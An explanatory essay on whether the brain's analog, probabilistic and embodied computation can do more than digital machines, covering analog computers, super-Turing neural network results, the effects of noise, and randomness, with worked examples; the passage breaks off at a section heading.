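# What the brain's analog, probabilistic and embodied machinery lets it compute, and how far digital machines can match it

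## What analog, probabilistic and embodied mean, and how to read a claim about them

Analog, probabilistic and embodied computation differ from how an ordinary digital computer works. A digital computer stores numbers as strings of 0s and 1s and changes them step by step according to fixed rules, ignoring small variations in the voltages that carry them. The brain is analog in that the voltage inside a nerve cell rises and falls smoothly, probabilistic in that the junctions between cells transmit signals partly by chance, and embodied in that it sits in a moving body whose actions change what the senses pick up next.

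Since the 1940s, scientists and philosophers have argued about whether these features matter. Some think the brain's abilities depend on them, so a digital machine could never match those abilities, or could do so only with an absurd amount of resources. Others regard the features as details of the substrate, the physical material and mechanism that carries out a computation, and expect the same computation to run just as well on silicon. They disagree partly because people use the key words, including "digital" and "analog", in several senses.

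### One equation on two machines

The philosopher Corey Maley uses thermometers to explain the difference between analog and digital representation. A digital thermometer shows twenty-nine degrees as a 2 followed by a 9, and a reader has to know that the 2 counts tens and the 9 counts ones. A mercury thermometer represents the temperature by the height of its column, which rises as the temperature does. Similarly, a digital computer holds 29 as the binary digits 11101, typically in five circuit elements at 5, 5, 5, 0 and 5 volts, while an electronic analog computer holds it as 29 volts in a single element. To add two numbers, the digital machine works through the digits place by place, and the analog machine adds two voltages.

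In analog computation, a physical magnitude, such as a voltage, stands for a quantity and changes as that quantity does. Digital computation operates on discrete symbols by rules that ignore small physical variations.

In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) solve the equation for exponential decay on both kinds of machine. A quantity decays exponentially when it shrinks at a rate proportional to what remains, as the charge on a leaky capacitor does. The equation is dx/dt = −λx, where λ sets the speed of the decay. If x starts at 1, the exact solution is x(t) = e^(−λt).

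The analog program is a wiring diagram, and the machine has no list of instructions or memory to fetch them from. Its main part is an integrator, a circuit whose output voltage is the running total of its input voltage with the sign reversed. The operator sets the output to a starting value of 1 and connects it back to the input through a component that multiplies by λ. Once the operator releases the circuit, the output falls at λ times its current value, as the equation requires, and so traces the decay curve.

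The digital program uses Euler's method, which replaces smooth change with many small jumps. With λ = 1 and a time step of 0.01, the program computes the current rate of change, multiplies it by 0.01, adds the result to x, and repeats. Each pass multiplies x by 0.99. After 100 passes, at time 1, x is 0.3660, against an exact value of 0.3679. A step ten times smaller takes 1,000 passes and gives 0.3677. The analog circuit has no stepping error, but its voltage also only approximates the curve because of noise, random variation in a physical signal that nobody can control or predict in detail. The circuit can also be very fast because all its elements work at once. Ulmann and colleagues give speed-up factors of roughly 100 to 10,000 over a one-second reference integrator for current programmable machines, and more than a million for some single-chip ones.

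An analog device can work in discrete steps. Maley thinks equating analog with continuous is the most common mistake about the subject, and the history of analog computers supports him. Some old analog computers contained a part with rotating hands, like a clock's, that switched between fixed voltages and so produced a function with sudden jumps. Engineers did not count the part as digital, because six volts still stood for the number six.

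### One signal from ear to wing

The nervous system mixes these kinds of process at almost every step. *What do we mean when we say the brain computes?*, a forum post, gives rough figures of 80 billion neurons (nerve cells) in a human brain and 10,000 synapses per neuron, which makes about 800 trillion synapses in total. A synapse is a junction where one neuron acts on another. A moth has far fewer, so its nervous system is easier to follow. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (Maley, 2022) retells the case of the noctuid moth, which the physiologist Kenneth Roeder studied. Bats hunt these moths by echolocation, and the moths can hear them coming.

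A bat's call reaches the moth as a continuous pressure wave, and the voltage in the cells of the moth's ear follows the wave up and down. Neurons further along receive their inputs as small, graded voltage changes, mostly on their dendrites, the branches where a neuron combines its inputs. Each change leaks away approximately by the decay equation above, with a time constant of around 10 milliseconds. Two inputs 2 milliseconds apart therefore nearly add up, because about 82% of the earlier one remains when the later one arrives. Less than 1% remains if they are 50 milliseconds apart.

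If the summed voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an all-or-none electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. This stage is discrete because a spike either happens or does not, but the timing is continuous because a spike can come at any instant. In the moth, a louder call produces more spikes per second, so the firing rate is a graded quantity built out of discrete events.

Transmission at the next synapse is partly random. An arriving spike makes the release of chemical transmitter more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so identical spikes may release a packet of transmitter on one occasion and nothing on the next. The packets are discrete and the number released is random, but they again produce a graded change in the receiving cell's voltage.

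Eventually spikes reach the wing muscles, which blend many separate pulses into a smooth force that drives the wings against the air. The moth steers away from a faint call, and flies erratically or folds its wings if the call is loud. Either response moves the moth, which changes how loud the next call is when it arrives, so what the moth hears depends partly on what its wings have just done.

Embodied computation is processing carried out partly by the body's mechanics or by its feedback loop with the world. The idea is older than the term. The mathematician John von Neumann described the control of blood pressure as a loop through both the nerves and the rest of the body in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. A nerve fires impulses that depend on the pressure, the impulses make muscle contract, the contraction changes the pressure through ordinary fluid mechanics,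 and the new pressure acts on the nerve again.

The account above is a simplification even for neurons. According to a news item from Rockefeller University Press, Henrik Alle and Jörg Geiger found that graded signals, below the threshold for a spike, travel to distant parts of neurons in the rat brain, though researchers had presumed that only spikes travelled that far. The neuroscientist Romain Brette notes in *Rate vs. timing (XVII) Analog vs. digital* that many neurons in the retina do not spike, that the voltages of neighbouring cells can interact directly through junctions, and that there is evidence that the shape of a spike can alter its effect at the next synapse.

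### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

The unreliable synapse is probabilistic in the plain sense that chance affects what happens. The word has another meaning, under which a system is probabilistic if it represents probabilities and updates them. The standard rule for updating is Bayesian inference, which revises the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to how well it predicts the evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

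P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose a neighbour's cat sits in a hedge on one evening in ten. The hedge rustles on 80% of the evenings when the cat is there and on 20% of the evenings when it is not. Over 1,000 evenings, the cat is there on 100, and the hedge rustles on 80 of them. The cat is absent on the other 900, and the wind rustles the hedge on 180 of those. So the cat is there on 80 of the 260 evenings with a rustle, or 31%. Hearing a rustle roughly triples the probability that the cat is there, but the cat is still more likely to be absent. A second clue, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise the probability to 64%.

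That arithmetic involves no randomness, and a pocket calculator can do it. A synapse that releases transmitter by chance, meanwhile, need not represent the probability of anything. Sampling is probabilistic in both senses, because it represents a probability distribution by drawing random examples from it. A device could generate imaginary evenings at random, keep only those with a rustle, and work out the fraction that include a cat, which would settle near 31%. Whether the brain uses its noise this way is an empirical question, and the existence of the noise doesn't answer it.

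### What a Turing machine can do

Asking whether a brain could do something that no digital computer can requires a definition of what digital computers can do in general, which Alan Turing supplied in 1936. He modeled it, as Maley notes, on the human computer, a person (usually a woman) whose job was to calculate by hand. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For example, to add one to a binary number, the head starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. This turns 11101 (29) into 11110 (30).

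A problem is Turing-computable if some Turing machine can solve it, given unlimited time and memory. Turing showed that one universal machine can imitate all the others, which is roughly why one laptop can run any program. He also proved that there are problems no Turing machine can solve. The best-known example is deciding, for any program, whether it will eventually stop.

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a step-by-step procedure can. It is not a theorem, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea, but every serious attempt to make the idea precise has produced the same class of solvable problems. Ulmann and colleagues distinguish two stronger claims that are often given the same name. The physical version is that no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine. The extended version is that a Turing machine can also imitate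 any reasonable physical device efficiently, with a slowdown that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers expect quantum computers to violate the extended version but not the physical one.

Anyone who calls a brain or a chip "super-Turing", in the strict sense that it can compute something no Turing machine can, is denying the physical Church-Turing thesis. Continuous quantities alone do not give a machine this ability. Ulmann and colleagues report that analog computers that must tolerate small disturbances can compute exactly what Turing machines can.

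### Which kind of computer is the brain?

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed that neurons are in effect logic gates. A neuron either fires or does not, so it can stand for true or false, and a network of neurons can carry out logical operations as a digital circuit does. McCulloch later called the nervous system "par excellence a logical machine" in *Why the Mind Is in the Head*.

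The neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard disagreed, and made his case mainly at the Macy conferences, ten meetings between 1946 and 1953 at which mathematicians, biologists and social scientists discussed feedback and information. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, he remarked at the first meeting that the brain's operations were much more analog than digital, and opened the seventh, in March 1950, by arguing this at length. The debate that followed frustrated many participants because, as the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini explains in The Brains Blog's *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, speakers used "digital" in different senses. Some applied it to anything discontinuous, others only to machines organised like digital computers, and others to information written in numerals. A train of spikes is digital in the first sense, but its rate can vary with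 the loudness of a sound much as the height of a column of mercury varies with temperature. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider eventually gave up on definitions and said, "We will use the words as best we can."

Few who write on the question now defend the idea that the brain is purely digital, and Turing rejected it in 1950. One of the three main alternatives is Maley's view that the brain is probably an analog computer. In the moth, one magnitude (spikes per second) represents another (the loudness of the call), and the nervous system uses that rate itself to select a manoeuvre. Maley considers the moth's brain literally a computer because he holds that a physical system computes when a mechanism manipulates representations through the property that does the representing.

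Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argue that neural computation is neither analog nor digital. As Piccinini summarised the argument on The Brains Blog, analog computation requires continuous signals and digital computation requires strings of digits. Spike trains are neither, because they are graded like continuous signals but consist of discrete spikes. Piccinini and Bahar conclude that neural computation is a distinct kind that needs its own mathematics.

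Maley and Piccinini accept the same facts about spikes but disagree about whether analog signals must be continuous. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (The Brains Blog, 2021), Piccinini concedes that he agrees with Maley's main conclusion given Maley's definition. They still disagree about whether the mathematics of analog computers helps describe neurons, a practical question whose answer may well differ between circuits.

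Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, in Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026), call the brain a hybrid in which continuous voltages and chemical gradients shape when spikes occur, and spikes in turn reshape the gradients. This description is hard to fault, and von Neumann had already called living organisms part digital and part analog in 1948. But he also noted that a vacuum tube, the switch inside the computers of the time, is a continuous device that behaves in an all-or-none way only under the right operating conditions. Transistors are continuous devices too, yet a laptop built from them is digital. A part counts as digital or analog because of how it functions in its normal place in the larger system, so continuous physics inside a neuron does not show that the continuity matters to what the neuron computes.

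### Four questions inside one claim

Whichever label fits, it does not settle what a digital machine can match. "The brain can do this because it is analog" may be a claim about any of four things, and the moth's escape helps to keep them apart:

- Can a digital machine compute it at all? Here that means asking whether any program could turn the sound at the ear into the right wing movements.
- How many operations would that take? The number depends heavily on whether the program must copy every ion channel in every neuron or only the overall relation between loudness and movement.
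- How much energy would the machine use, compared with the moth?
- Could a digitally controlled machine show the same behaviour, and get away from bats as often? It might do so without copying the neurons at all, and a perfect simulation of the neurons might still fail for want of a decent pair of wings.

These answers can differ completely, and a catchy name can hide which of them the evidence supports. Texas A&M University's *Artificial intelligence that uses less energy by mimicking the human brain* (2025) announced as "Super-Turing AI" the work that Lee, Shenoy and colleagues published in *HfZrO-based synaptic resistor circuit for a Super-Turing intelligent system* (2025). Their circuit stores what it has learned in the same components that process its inputs, so it does not have to move data between memory and processor. In a test it helped a drone find its way through a complex environment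 without prior training, faster and with less energy than conventional AI.

*Super-Turing synaptic resistor circuits for intelligent morphing wing*, which describes a closely related circuit, uses "super-Turing" to mean that the circuit runs two equations at the same time. This is a much more modest claim than computing the uncomputable, which the name suggests. The first equation, Iₙ = Σₘ wₙₘxₘ, gives the circuit's output by multiplying each input x by the strength w of an artificial synapse and adding the results. The second, dwₙₘ/dt = αzₙxₘ, describes its learning, in which each strength changes in proportion to the product of the input and a signal z at the output. Any laptop can do the multiplications and additions, and can update the strengths in small steps, just as Euler's method does for exponential decay.

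So the circuit is not evidence against the Church–Turing thesis. The evidence concerns energy and speed, along with some behaviour in the drone test, so it doesn't show that brain-like hardware can compute anything a digital computer can't. The circuit can still be useful even though a laptop can run both equations, because a drone has to carry its own battery and its energy supply is limited.

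## Checking whether continuous quantities compute what digital machines cannot

A circuit can be called "super-Turing" without computing anything new, but some theorists make the stronger claim that a machine working with continuous quantities could solve problems no Turing machine can. Their proofs are correct, but they rest on questionable assumptions about physical systems. Most of the disagreement is about how many digits of a voltage, or of a synapse's strength, can affect a result.

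### What an ideal analog computer can do

The standard mathematical model of an analog computer, the general purpose analog computer (GPAC), is an idealised version of a real machine. In 1931 Vannevar Bush and his group at MIT built the differential analyser, which used shafts and rotating discs to solve differential equations. Bournez and Pouly (2018), in *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation*, trace the idea to Lord Kelvin, who in 1876 proposed joining mechanical integrators together to calculate tides. Engineers needed another fifty years to solve the mechanical problems. Claude Shannon, who worked on Bush's machine as a student, published the GPAC model in 1941.

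A GPAC has four kinds of unit: one outputs a constant, one adds, one multiplies and one integrates. An operator may wire together any finite number of them, including in loops. The exponential decay circuit is a GPAC with one integrator. Two integrators in a loop produce a sine and a cosine because they solve y₁′ = y₂ and y₂′ = −y₁, where the prime marks a rate of change.

Some wirings have no solution, or several, and mathematicians took decades to repair Shannon's account of what the machine can produce. The modern version replaces the wiring diagram with a system of equations

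y′ = p(y),

where y is a list of quantities and p is a list of polynomials in them. Programming the machine means choosing the polynomials and the starting values.

Shannon's machine, the GPAC, has no input except time. It *generates* a function f if one of its wires carries the value f(t) at time t. It cannot generate some ordinary functions. The best-known example is the Gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole (Γ(5) = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). Every function that a GPAC generates satisfies some polynomial equation linking the function to its own derivatives, and Hölder proved that Gamma satisfies none. The mathematician Lee Rubel called the GPAC "a limited machine" and designed an extended one.

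A laptop can work on Γ(x) for a while after receiving x, rather than having to produce it at time x, and it takes longer if the user wants more digits. A GPAC can have the same freedom. The operator enters x as a starting value and waits for one of the quantities to settle. For example, if y starts at 0 and follows y′ = 1 − xy with a fixed positive x, it settles at 1/x. With x = 2, y reaches 0.432 at time 1 and 0.49998 at time 5. A GPAC *computes* a function if it can approach the right value in this way with a known limit on the error, and in this sense it computes Gamma too.

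Under that definition, Ulmann and colleagues report, a GPAC can compute a real function on a closed, bounded interval if and only if a Turing machine can. A Turing machine computes a real function f if it can produce f(x) to any requested accuracy, given better and better approximations to x. The equivalence doesn't require special constants, because a polynomial equation with rational coefficients (ratios of whole numbers) can imitate any Turing machine. It is therefore also wrong to dismiss analog computers as inferior, imprecise versions of digital ones, at least for the ideal machine.

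### A weight with infinitely many digits

Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, reached a different answer by allowing constants that are not rational. Their machine is a recurrent network, meaning that the neurons' outputs feed back into the network. At each tick, neuron i updates its value by the rule

xᵢ(t+1) = σ( Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Σⱼ bᵢⱼuⱼ(t) + cᵢ ).

Here the u's are the inputs, the a's, b's and c's are fixed weights, and σ clips its argument to the range from 0 to 1. Inputs and outputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the number of neurons never grows. If all the weights are rational, the network can compute exactly what a Turing machine can, at a comparable speed. If the weights can be any real numbers, the network can decide every problem in the class P/poly in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.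 Given exponential time, it can answer every yes-or-no question about strings, including those no Turing machine can answer.

The class P contains the problems that an ordinary Turing machine can decide in polynomial time. P/poly contains the problems it can decide in polynomial time when it also receives an advice string, which may be polynomially long and may depend on the input's length n but not on the particular input. The advice need not be computable. Suppose we number all computer programs and write the question of whether program n ever stops as a row of n ones. There is only one question of each length, so a single bit of advice answers it. Turing proved that no program can compute all those bits, yet the problem is in P/poly.

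Siegelmann and Sontag's network stores its advice in one weight. The advice consists of a logic circuit for each input length, which answers the question for inputs of that length. They write each circuit as a row of digits using only 0, 2, 4 and 6, put an 8 in front of it, string the infinitely many circuits together, and read the result as the base-9 digits of the weight. A group of 16 neurons shifts the digits out one at a time, counts the 8s until it reaches the circuit for the current input length, and passes that circuit to a second group, which runs it. The complete network needs roughly a thousand neurons, and all its other weights can be rational.

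So the uncomputable information has to be in the weight before the network starts. For the network to tell which programs stop, somebody would have to set the weight to a number whose digits already list them. Cabessa and Strozecki (2023), in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, show how closely a network's power depends on the information in its weights. They rank weights by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of digits, and find an infinite hierarchy of classes between P and P/poly. A weight equal to π adds no power, because a short program can print its digits quickly.

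Brains learn, so a model with fixed weights may not describe them well. Networks whose weights change over time reach P/poly, even if each weight only switches between two values, but the extra information lies in the endless sequence of changes. If a computable learning rule acting on computable inputs produces the changes, a Turing machine can reproduce them, and the network has no advantage over it.

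Siegelmann and Sontag suggest that the special weight could be a physical constant, such as a resistance or the stiffness of a spring, rather than a value someone sets by hand. Such constants may not be computable numbers, yet they still influence what a system does. A roboticist or neuroscientist might say the same of the true strength of a synapse. This is a fair description of classical physics, but the argument also needs the constant's digits to list which programs stop. Almost every real number is uncomputable, but almost none has such digits, so a constant set at random would almost certainly be useless as advice.

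Their proof shows that a network running for T steps depends only on the first cT digits of its weights, for some constant c. In any run that anyone could observe, some network with rational weights would therefore behave identically. They make the same point about the spring, and say that the difference lies in its long-term behaviour.

### A stack of bits in one neuron

The physical problem shows up at much smaller scales than infinity. Like the trick with the weight, the rational networks that imitate Turing machines store many bits in one number, and a simple version fits on the back of an envelope. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, gives the formulas for a stack, a pile of bits on which a program can only add or remove the top one. The neuron's value v lies between 0 and 1, and an empty stack is 0. To push a bit a onto the stack,

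push: v → (v + 2a + 1)/4.

This makes the new bit the first base-4 digit of v, written as 1 if the bit is 0 and as 3 if the bit is 1. The top bit is therefore 0 when v lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and 1 when v is at least 3/4. To remove it,

pop: v → 4v − 2 × (top bit) − 1.

Pushing 1, then 0, then 1 takes v from 0 to 0.75, then 0.4375, then 0.859375. The last value is above 3/4, so the top bit is 1. Popping it restores the value before the last push, 4 × 0.859375 − 3 = 0.4375. With perfect arithmetic, one neuron can hold a million bits this way, and a few neurons with two such stacks can serve as the whole tape of a Turing machine.

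Suppose the stored value v is off by 0.001, or 0.1% of the neuron's range, which would be quite good for an analog component. Each pop multiplies v by four, and so multiplies the error by four too. To read a bit, the circuit checks whether v is above or below 0.625, the midpoint between 1/2 and 3/4, so in the worst case it can tolerate an error of 0.125.

| Bit being read | Pops so far | Error in v | Readable? |
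|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.001 | yes |
| 2nd | 1 | 0.004 | yes |
| 3rd | 2 | 0.016 | yes |
| 4th | 3 | 0.064 | yes |
| 5th | 4 | 0.256 | no |

The neuron holds four reliable bits. It still holds four if each pop adds a fresh error of 0.001 to the existing one, since the error at the fourth bit is then 0.085. Cutting the noise a thousandfold adds only five more bits, and storing 100 bits would require noise below about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ of the range. A digital memory stores 100 bits in 100 separate cells, each of which can be fairly imprecise because it only has to distinguish two levels.

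Bates's library has the same limit on an ordinary computer. One of its networks performs a whole step of the stack machine in a single layer and packs its stacks in base 40 instead of base 4. The computer stores v as a 64-bit floating-point number, which keeps 53 binary digits. Each pop multiplies the rounding error by 40, which uses up about 5.3 of those digits, so only nine pops are reliable. That is enough to check whether the brackets match in an expression eight brackets long. By the same arithmetic, a base-4 stack would allow about 26 pops, and Bates found the base-4 network stable on typical inputs, but any fixed precision limits the number of reliable pops.

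Synapses appear to be much less precise than a 64-bit number. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, cites estimates of 4 to 5 bits per synapse. At that precision, about one part in 16 or 32, a base-4 stack would hold one or two bits. Even if those estimates are much too low, the stack would still hold few bits, because each further bit needs four times the precision. Siegelmann and Sontag themselves wrote that their work, which implicitly assumes infinite precision, was perhaps "not at all relevant" to understanding cognition, since researchers often take neurons to be low-precision devices. They left open the possibility that limited precision reflects the observers rather than the system's internal workings, but this is hard to reconcile with noise that arises inside neurons, such as the random release of transmitter.

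### What noise takes away

The stack example concerns one method of storing information, but several theorems cover all methods at once. They describe a machine's power by the sets of strings it can recognise, called languages. A language is *regular* if a device with a fixed number of internal states can recognise it. The strings with an even number of 1s form a regular language, because the device only has to remember whether the count so far is even or odd. The language of correctly matched brackets is not regular, because the number of brackets still open can grow without limit. A language is *definite* if only the last few symbols matter, as with the strings that end in 01. The language of strings with an even number of 1s is not definite, because adding a 1 at the start changes the answer.

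Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in 1998 that a large family of analog machines can recognise only regular languages when subject to noise of limited size. In 1999, Maass and Sontag showed that networks with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, in which an error of any size has some chance of occurring, recognise only definite languages. *On Probabilistic Analog Automata* (Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann, 2018) generalises both results, and its proof is short enough to follow in outline.

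With noise present, reading a string leaves the machine with a probability distribution over possible states. For its answers to be reliable, the distributions that count as "yes" must differ from those that count as "no" by at least some fixed amount. Reading more symbols through the same noisy steps can never make two distributions more different. So if two strings lead to distributions that differ by less than the fixed amount, the machine must give both the same answer, even after the same symbols are added to each. Under mild conditions on the noise, a finite number of regions, each narrower than that amount, covers every distribution the machine can reach. The machine can therefore distinguish only finitely many classes of strings, like a device with a fixed number of states.

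Gaussian noise does more damage because it steadily erases information about earlier inputs. If each step removes 1% of the remaining difference between two input histories, less than a third of the difference is left after 110 steps. Eventually it falls below any threshold, so early symbols no longer affect the answer.

These limits apply to laptops too, so they don't show that brains are weaker. A laptop has finite memory, so it has a fixed, though enormous, number of states, and heat gives each memory cell a tiny chance of flipping. Over an infinitely long input, a laptop would also forget. The theorems fix the size of the machine and the level of noise, then allow inputs of any length. Engineers escape them by adding memory cells and correcting errors. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012), give the ordinary computer with random-access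 memory as a physical system that is both robust and as powerful as a Turing machine, and say they know of no way to build a robust Turing machine from a system with a fixed number of continuous variables. The results also depend on the noise model, and Bournez and Campagnolo, in *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), report that researchers have not agreed on a realistic one.

This is consistent with the finding that analog machines which tolerate small disturbances have exactly the power of Turing machines, because the noise theorems set one noise level for all inputs, whereas the robustness result requires only that each input have some amount of disturbance, greater than zero, that leaves the answer unchanged. That amount may shrink as inputs get longer. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) uses a digital counterpart, a Turing machine whose tape becomes unreliable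 beyond n squares from the head, where n can be as large as one likes.

Under the weaker requirement, a digital computer can always compute the analog machine's answer. It simulates the machine while keeping track of every state that a disturbance of a given size could lead to. If all of them give the same answer, it stops. Otherwise it halves the disturbance and tries again. The search ends because some disturbance is small enough to be harmless. Siegelmann and Sontag also describe their networks as mildly robust, but they mean only that a network with the special weight tolerates small enough errors up to a given time. If the answer must survive small changes in the weight however long the network runs, the super-Turing power disappears, because the weight's far-off digits can no longer affect the answer.

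Another argument for super-Turing physics is that no program can work out where some continuous systems, possibly including the brain, will end up. But the same is true of a laptop, since no program can tell in general whether the laptop's current program will ever stop. *Robustness of non-computability* (2021) makes this point about a digital computer described through its analog voltages. An uncomputable future therefore doesn't show that a system computes anything uncomputable. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas found that small random noise removes this kind of uncomputability from the systems they studied, in the sense that a program can then calculate the long-run statistics.

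### Exact numbers and medical images

A more recent version of the claim concerns a task that matters to hospitals. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware*, consider how to reconstruct an image from too few measurements, as an MRI scanner may have to do. The scanner records

y = Ax + e,

where x is the unknown image written as a list of numbers, the matrix A describes the scanner, and e is measurement noise. With fewer measurements than unknowns, many images fit. One standard method, basis pursuit, chooses the image with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit the data to within a tolerance ε. This tends to favour images with many zeros.

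The same three researchers had shown in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022) that no Turing machine can solve this problem for every A and y of a given size. In the newer paper they prove that a Blum–Shub–Smale (BSS) machine can solve it when all the numbers are real. Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale introduced this idealised computer in 1989. It stores, adds, multiplies and compares real numbers exactly. In the proof, they write each unknown as the difference of two non-negative numbers, which turns the task into minimising a polynomial over a region defined by polynomial inequalities. A method that goes back to Alfred Tarski solves any such task in a finite number of additions, multiplications and comparisons.

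A toy scanner with two pixels and one measurement shows where the digital machine fails. It measures a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ and gets y = 1, with a tolerance of 0.1. The correct image is the one that reaches 0.9 with the smallest sum of absolute pixel values, so it uses only the pixel with the larger coefficient. Let a₁ be 1. If a₂ is slightly above 1, the correct image is very close to (0, 0.9), and if a₂ is slightly below 1, it is (0.9, 0). A digital program must answer after reading a₂ to some finite accuracy. If that reading is compatible with both cases, no single output is close to both correct images. The BSS machine compares the two coefficients exactly and picks the right pixel.

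No physical scanner or circuit can make that comparison. *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) analyses basis pursuit with inputs that can be approximated as closely as the user likes but are never exact. In that setting the BSS machine fails just as the Turing machine does. Boche and colleagues accept this, but reply that approximate inputs neglect the core strength of BSS machines, which is to process real numbers without error. The reply is right about the mathematical model but doesn't support the case for analog hardware, because a noisy voltage is an approximate input. Even Siegelmann and Sontag, who allowed infinitely precise weights, refused to give their neurons exact comparisons, arguing that no physical device can clearly separate two values that are arbitrarily close.

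The BSS machine is also an odd model of analog hardware because it cannot compute a square root exactly, while a Turing machine can approximate one as closely as anyone wants. The BSS machine therefore cannot solve basis pursuit with complex numbers, the natural form for MRI data, unless the problem is changed slightly. A Turing machine still cannot solve the changed problem. Boche and colleagues say that no analog device of this kind currently exists and that the effects of noise still need study. *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (2024), which continues this line of work, gives expected energy savings as the main present advantage of brain-inspired chips.

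The digital failure is also milder than it sounds. In the two-pixel case, both candidate images have nearly the same total, so a program that picks the wrong one still returns an image that is almost optimal by the method's standard. A program built for one scanner, with a known A, may face no obstacle. The theorem does rule out a general program that guarantees an image close to the correct one for every possible scanner. This matters for certified medical software, but an analog chip would not provide that guarantee either.

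### Measuring speed without a clock

Even if noisy analog machines can't compute more than digital ones, they might compute the same things much faster. Under the extended Church–Turing thesis, they can be at most polynomially faster. Testing this thesis on analog computers requires a way to count their "steps", and clock time is useless for that.

Replacing the system y′ = p(y) with y′ = k·p(y) makes it run k times faster, and the equation is still polynomial. The speed-up can also grow over time. If we add a quantity z that starts at 1 and follows z′ = z, and let y′ = z·p(y), then z grows exponentially and the new system reaches at time t the state that the old one reached at time eᵗ − 1. A calculation that took a billion seconds now takes about 21. In theory, one extra integrator can make any analog computation exponentially faster.

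But z has to climb to about a billion in the accelerated system. This suggests measuring the length of the path that the quantities trace as they change, which is the integral of their combined speed, ∫ |y′(t)| dt. Following the same path faster doesn't change its length. Since z alone travels a distance of about a billion, speeding up the system gains nothing by this measure. Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016) proved in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* that length is the right counterpart of digital running time. A Turing machine can compute a function in polynomial time if and only if some polynomial differential equation computes it along a path of polynomial length.

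The extended Church-Turing thesis therefore holds for this large family of analog machines if the length of a machine's path counts as its running time. Anyone who claims that an analog device solves a hard problem exponentially faster than a digital computer has to show that its path stays short and that it doesn't rely on voltages that grow exponentially with problem size. The result doesn't cover quantum computers or devices whose physics can't be described by polynomial equations.

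Ulmann and colleagues report that the memory a Turing machine uses corresponds to the precision that the continuous quantities must keep, as the base-4 stack suggests. To keep a value to 200 binary places, a digital machine needs 200 memory cells, while an analog component would need noise of less than one part in 10⁶⁰. In practice, a digital computer can therefore often simulate an ideal analog machine more easily than an engineer can build one. Turing used a related argument in 1950 against the objection that the nervous system is continuous.

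The extended thesis allows large practical gains because it ignores any fixed factor. A chip whose integrators run a million times faster than a one-second reference doesn't contradict it. Neurons are poorly suited to gaining speed this way, however, because their voltages leak away over about 10 milliseconds, during which a 3-gigahertz processor goes through 30 million clock cycles.

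## Checking what randomness adds

Noise limits what an analog machine can do, but many researchers think it also helps the brain. Programs that make random choices can be shorter and faster than programs that don't, and random activity in neurons may represent uncertainty. So a claim that randomness helps the brain may be about what the brain can compute, how fast it computes, or how it reasons with probabilities, and the evidence is quite different in each case.

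### Coin flips compute nothing new

In 1956, De Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, including Claude Shannon, asked in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* whether a machine with a random device can produce anything that an ordinary machine cannot. They imagined a computer that reads an endless tape of 0s and 1s generated by coin flips. They proved that if such a machine, using a fair coin, prints a particular infinite sequence with probability above zero, then some program without a coin prints it too.

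For the proof, suppose the machine prints the sequence S with probability 10%. We can list non-overlapping finite openings, such as "heads, tails, tails", so that every infinite series of coin flips leading to S starts with one of them, and their total probability is barely more than 10%, say 11%. When the flips start with one of these openings, the machine prints S 10/11 of the time on average, so after at least one of them it prints S at least 10/11 of the time.

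The second step builds a program that contains that opening. To find each symbol of S in turn, the program simulates the machine on every possible continuation of the flips, for longer and longer, until continuations with more than half the probability agree on a symbol, which it then prints. Unsuccessful continuations have at most 1/11 of the probability, so a wrong symbol never gets a majority, and the right one always does eventually. We may not know which opening to use, but it is a finite string, so a program that contains it exists.

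A fair coin produces an uncomputable sequence with probability one. This doesn't conflict with the 1956 paper's theorem, which covers only sequences with some chance of appearing, because any *particular* sequence of flips has probability zero. Phillips, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, a set of slides on the paper, objects that the coin example makes the result look like nonsense. But a machine that must say which programs eventually stop needs one particular sequence of answers. Coin flips get the first 20 answers right about once in a million attempts, and all of them right with probability zero.

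The theorem also requires that a program can compute the coin's bias. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability whose binary digits encode which programs stop. A machine could then flip it repeatedly and read the digits off the proportion of heads. One of the 1956 example machines works this way and uses 100ˢ flips to find the s-th digit, so the 20th digit takes 10⁴⁰ flips. As with uncomputable advice stored in a network's weight, the answers must be in the coin's bias from the start. The method also works for networks whose neurons fire with real-valued probabilities.

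### When guessing beats counting

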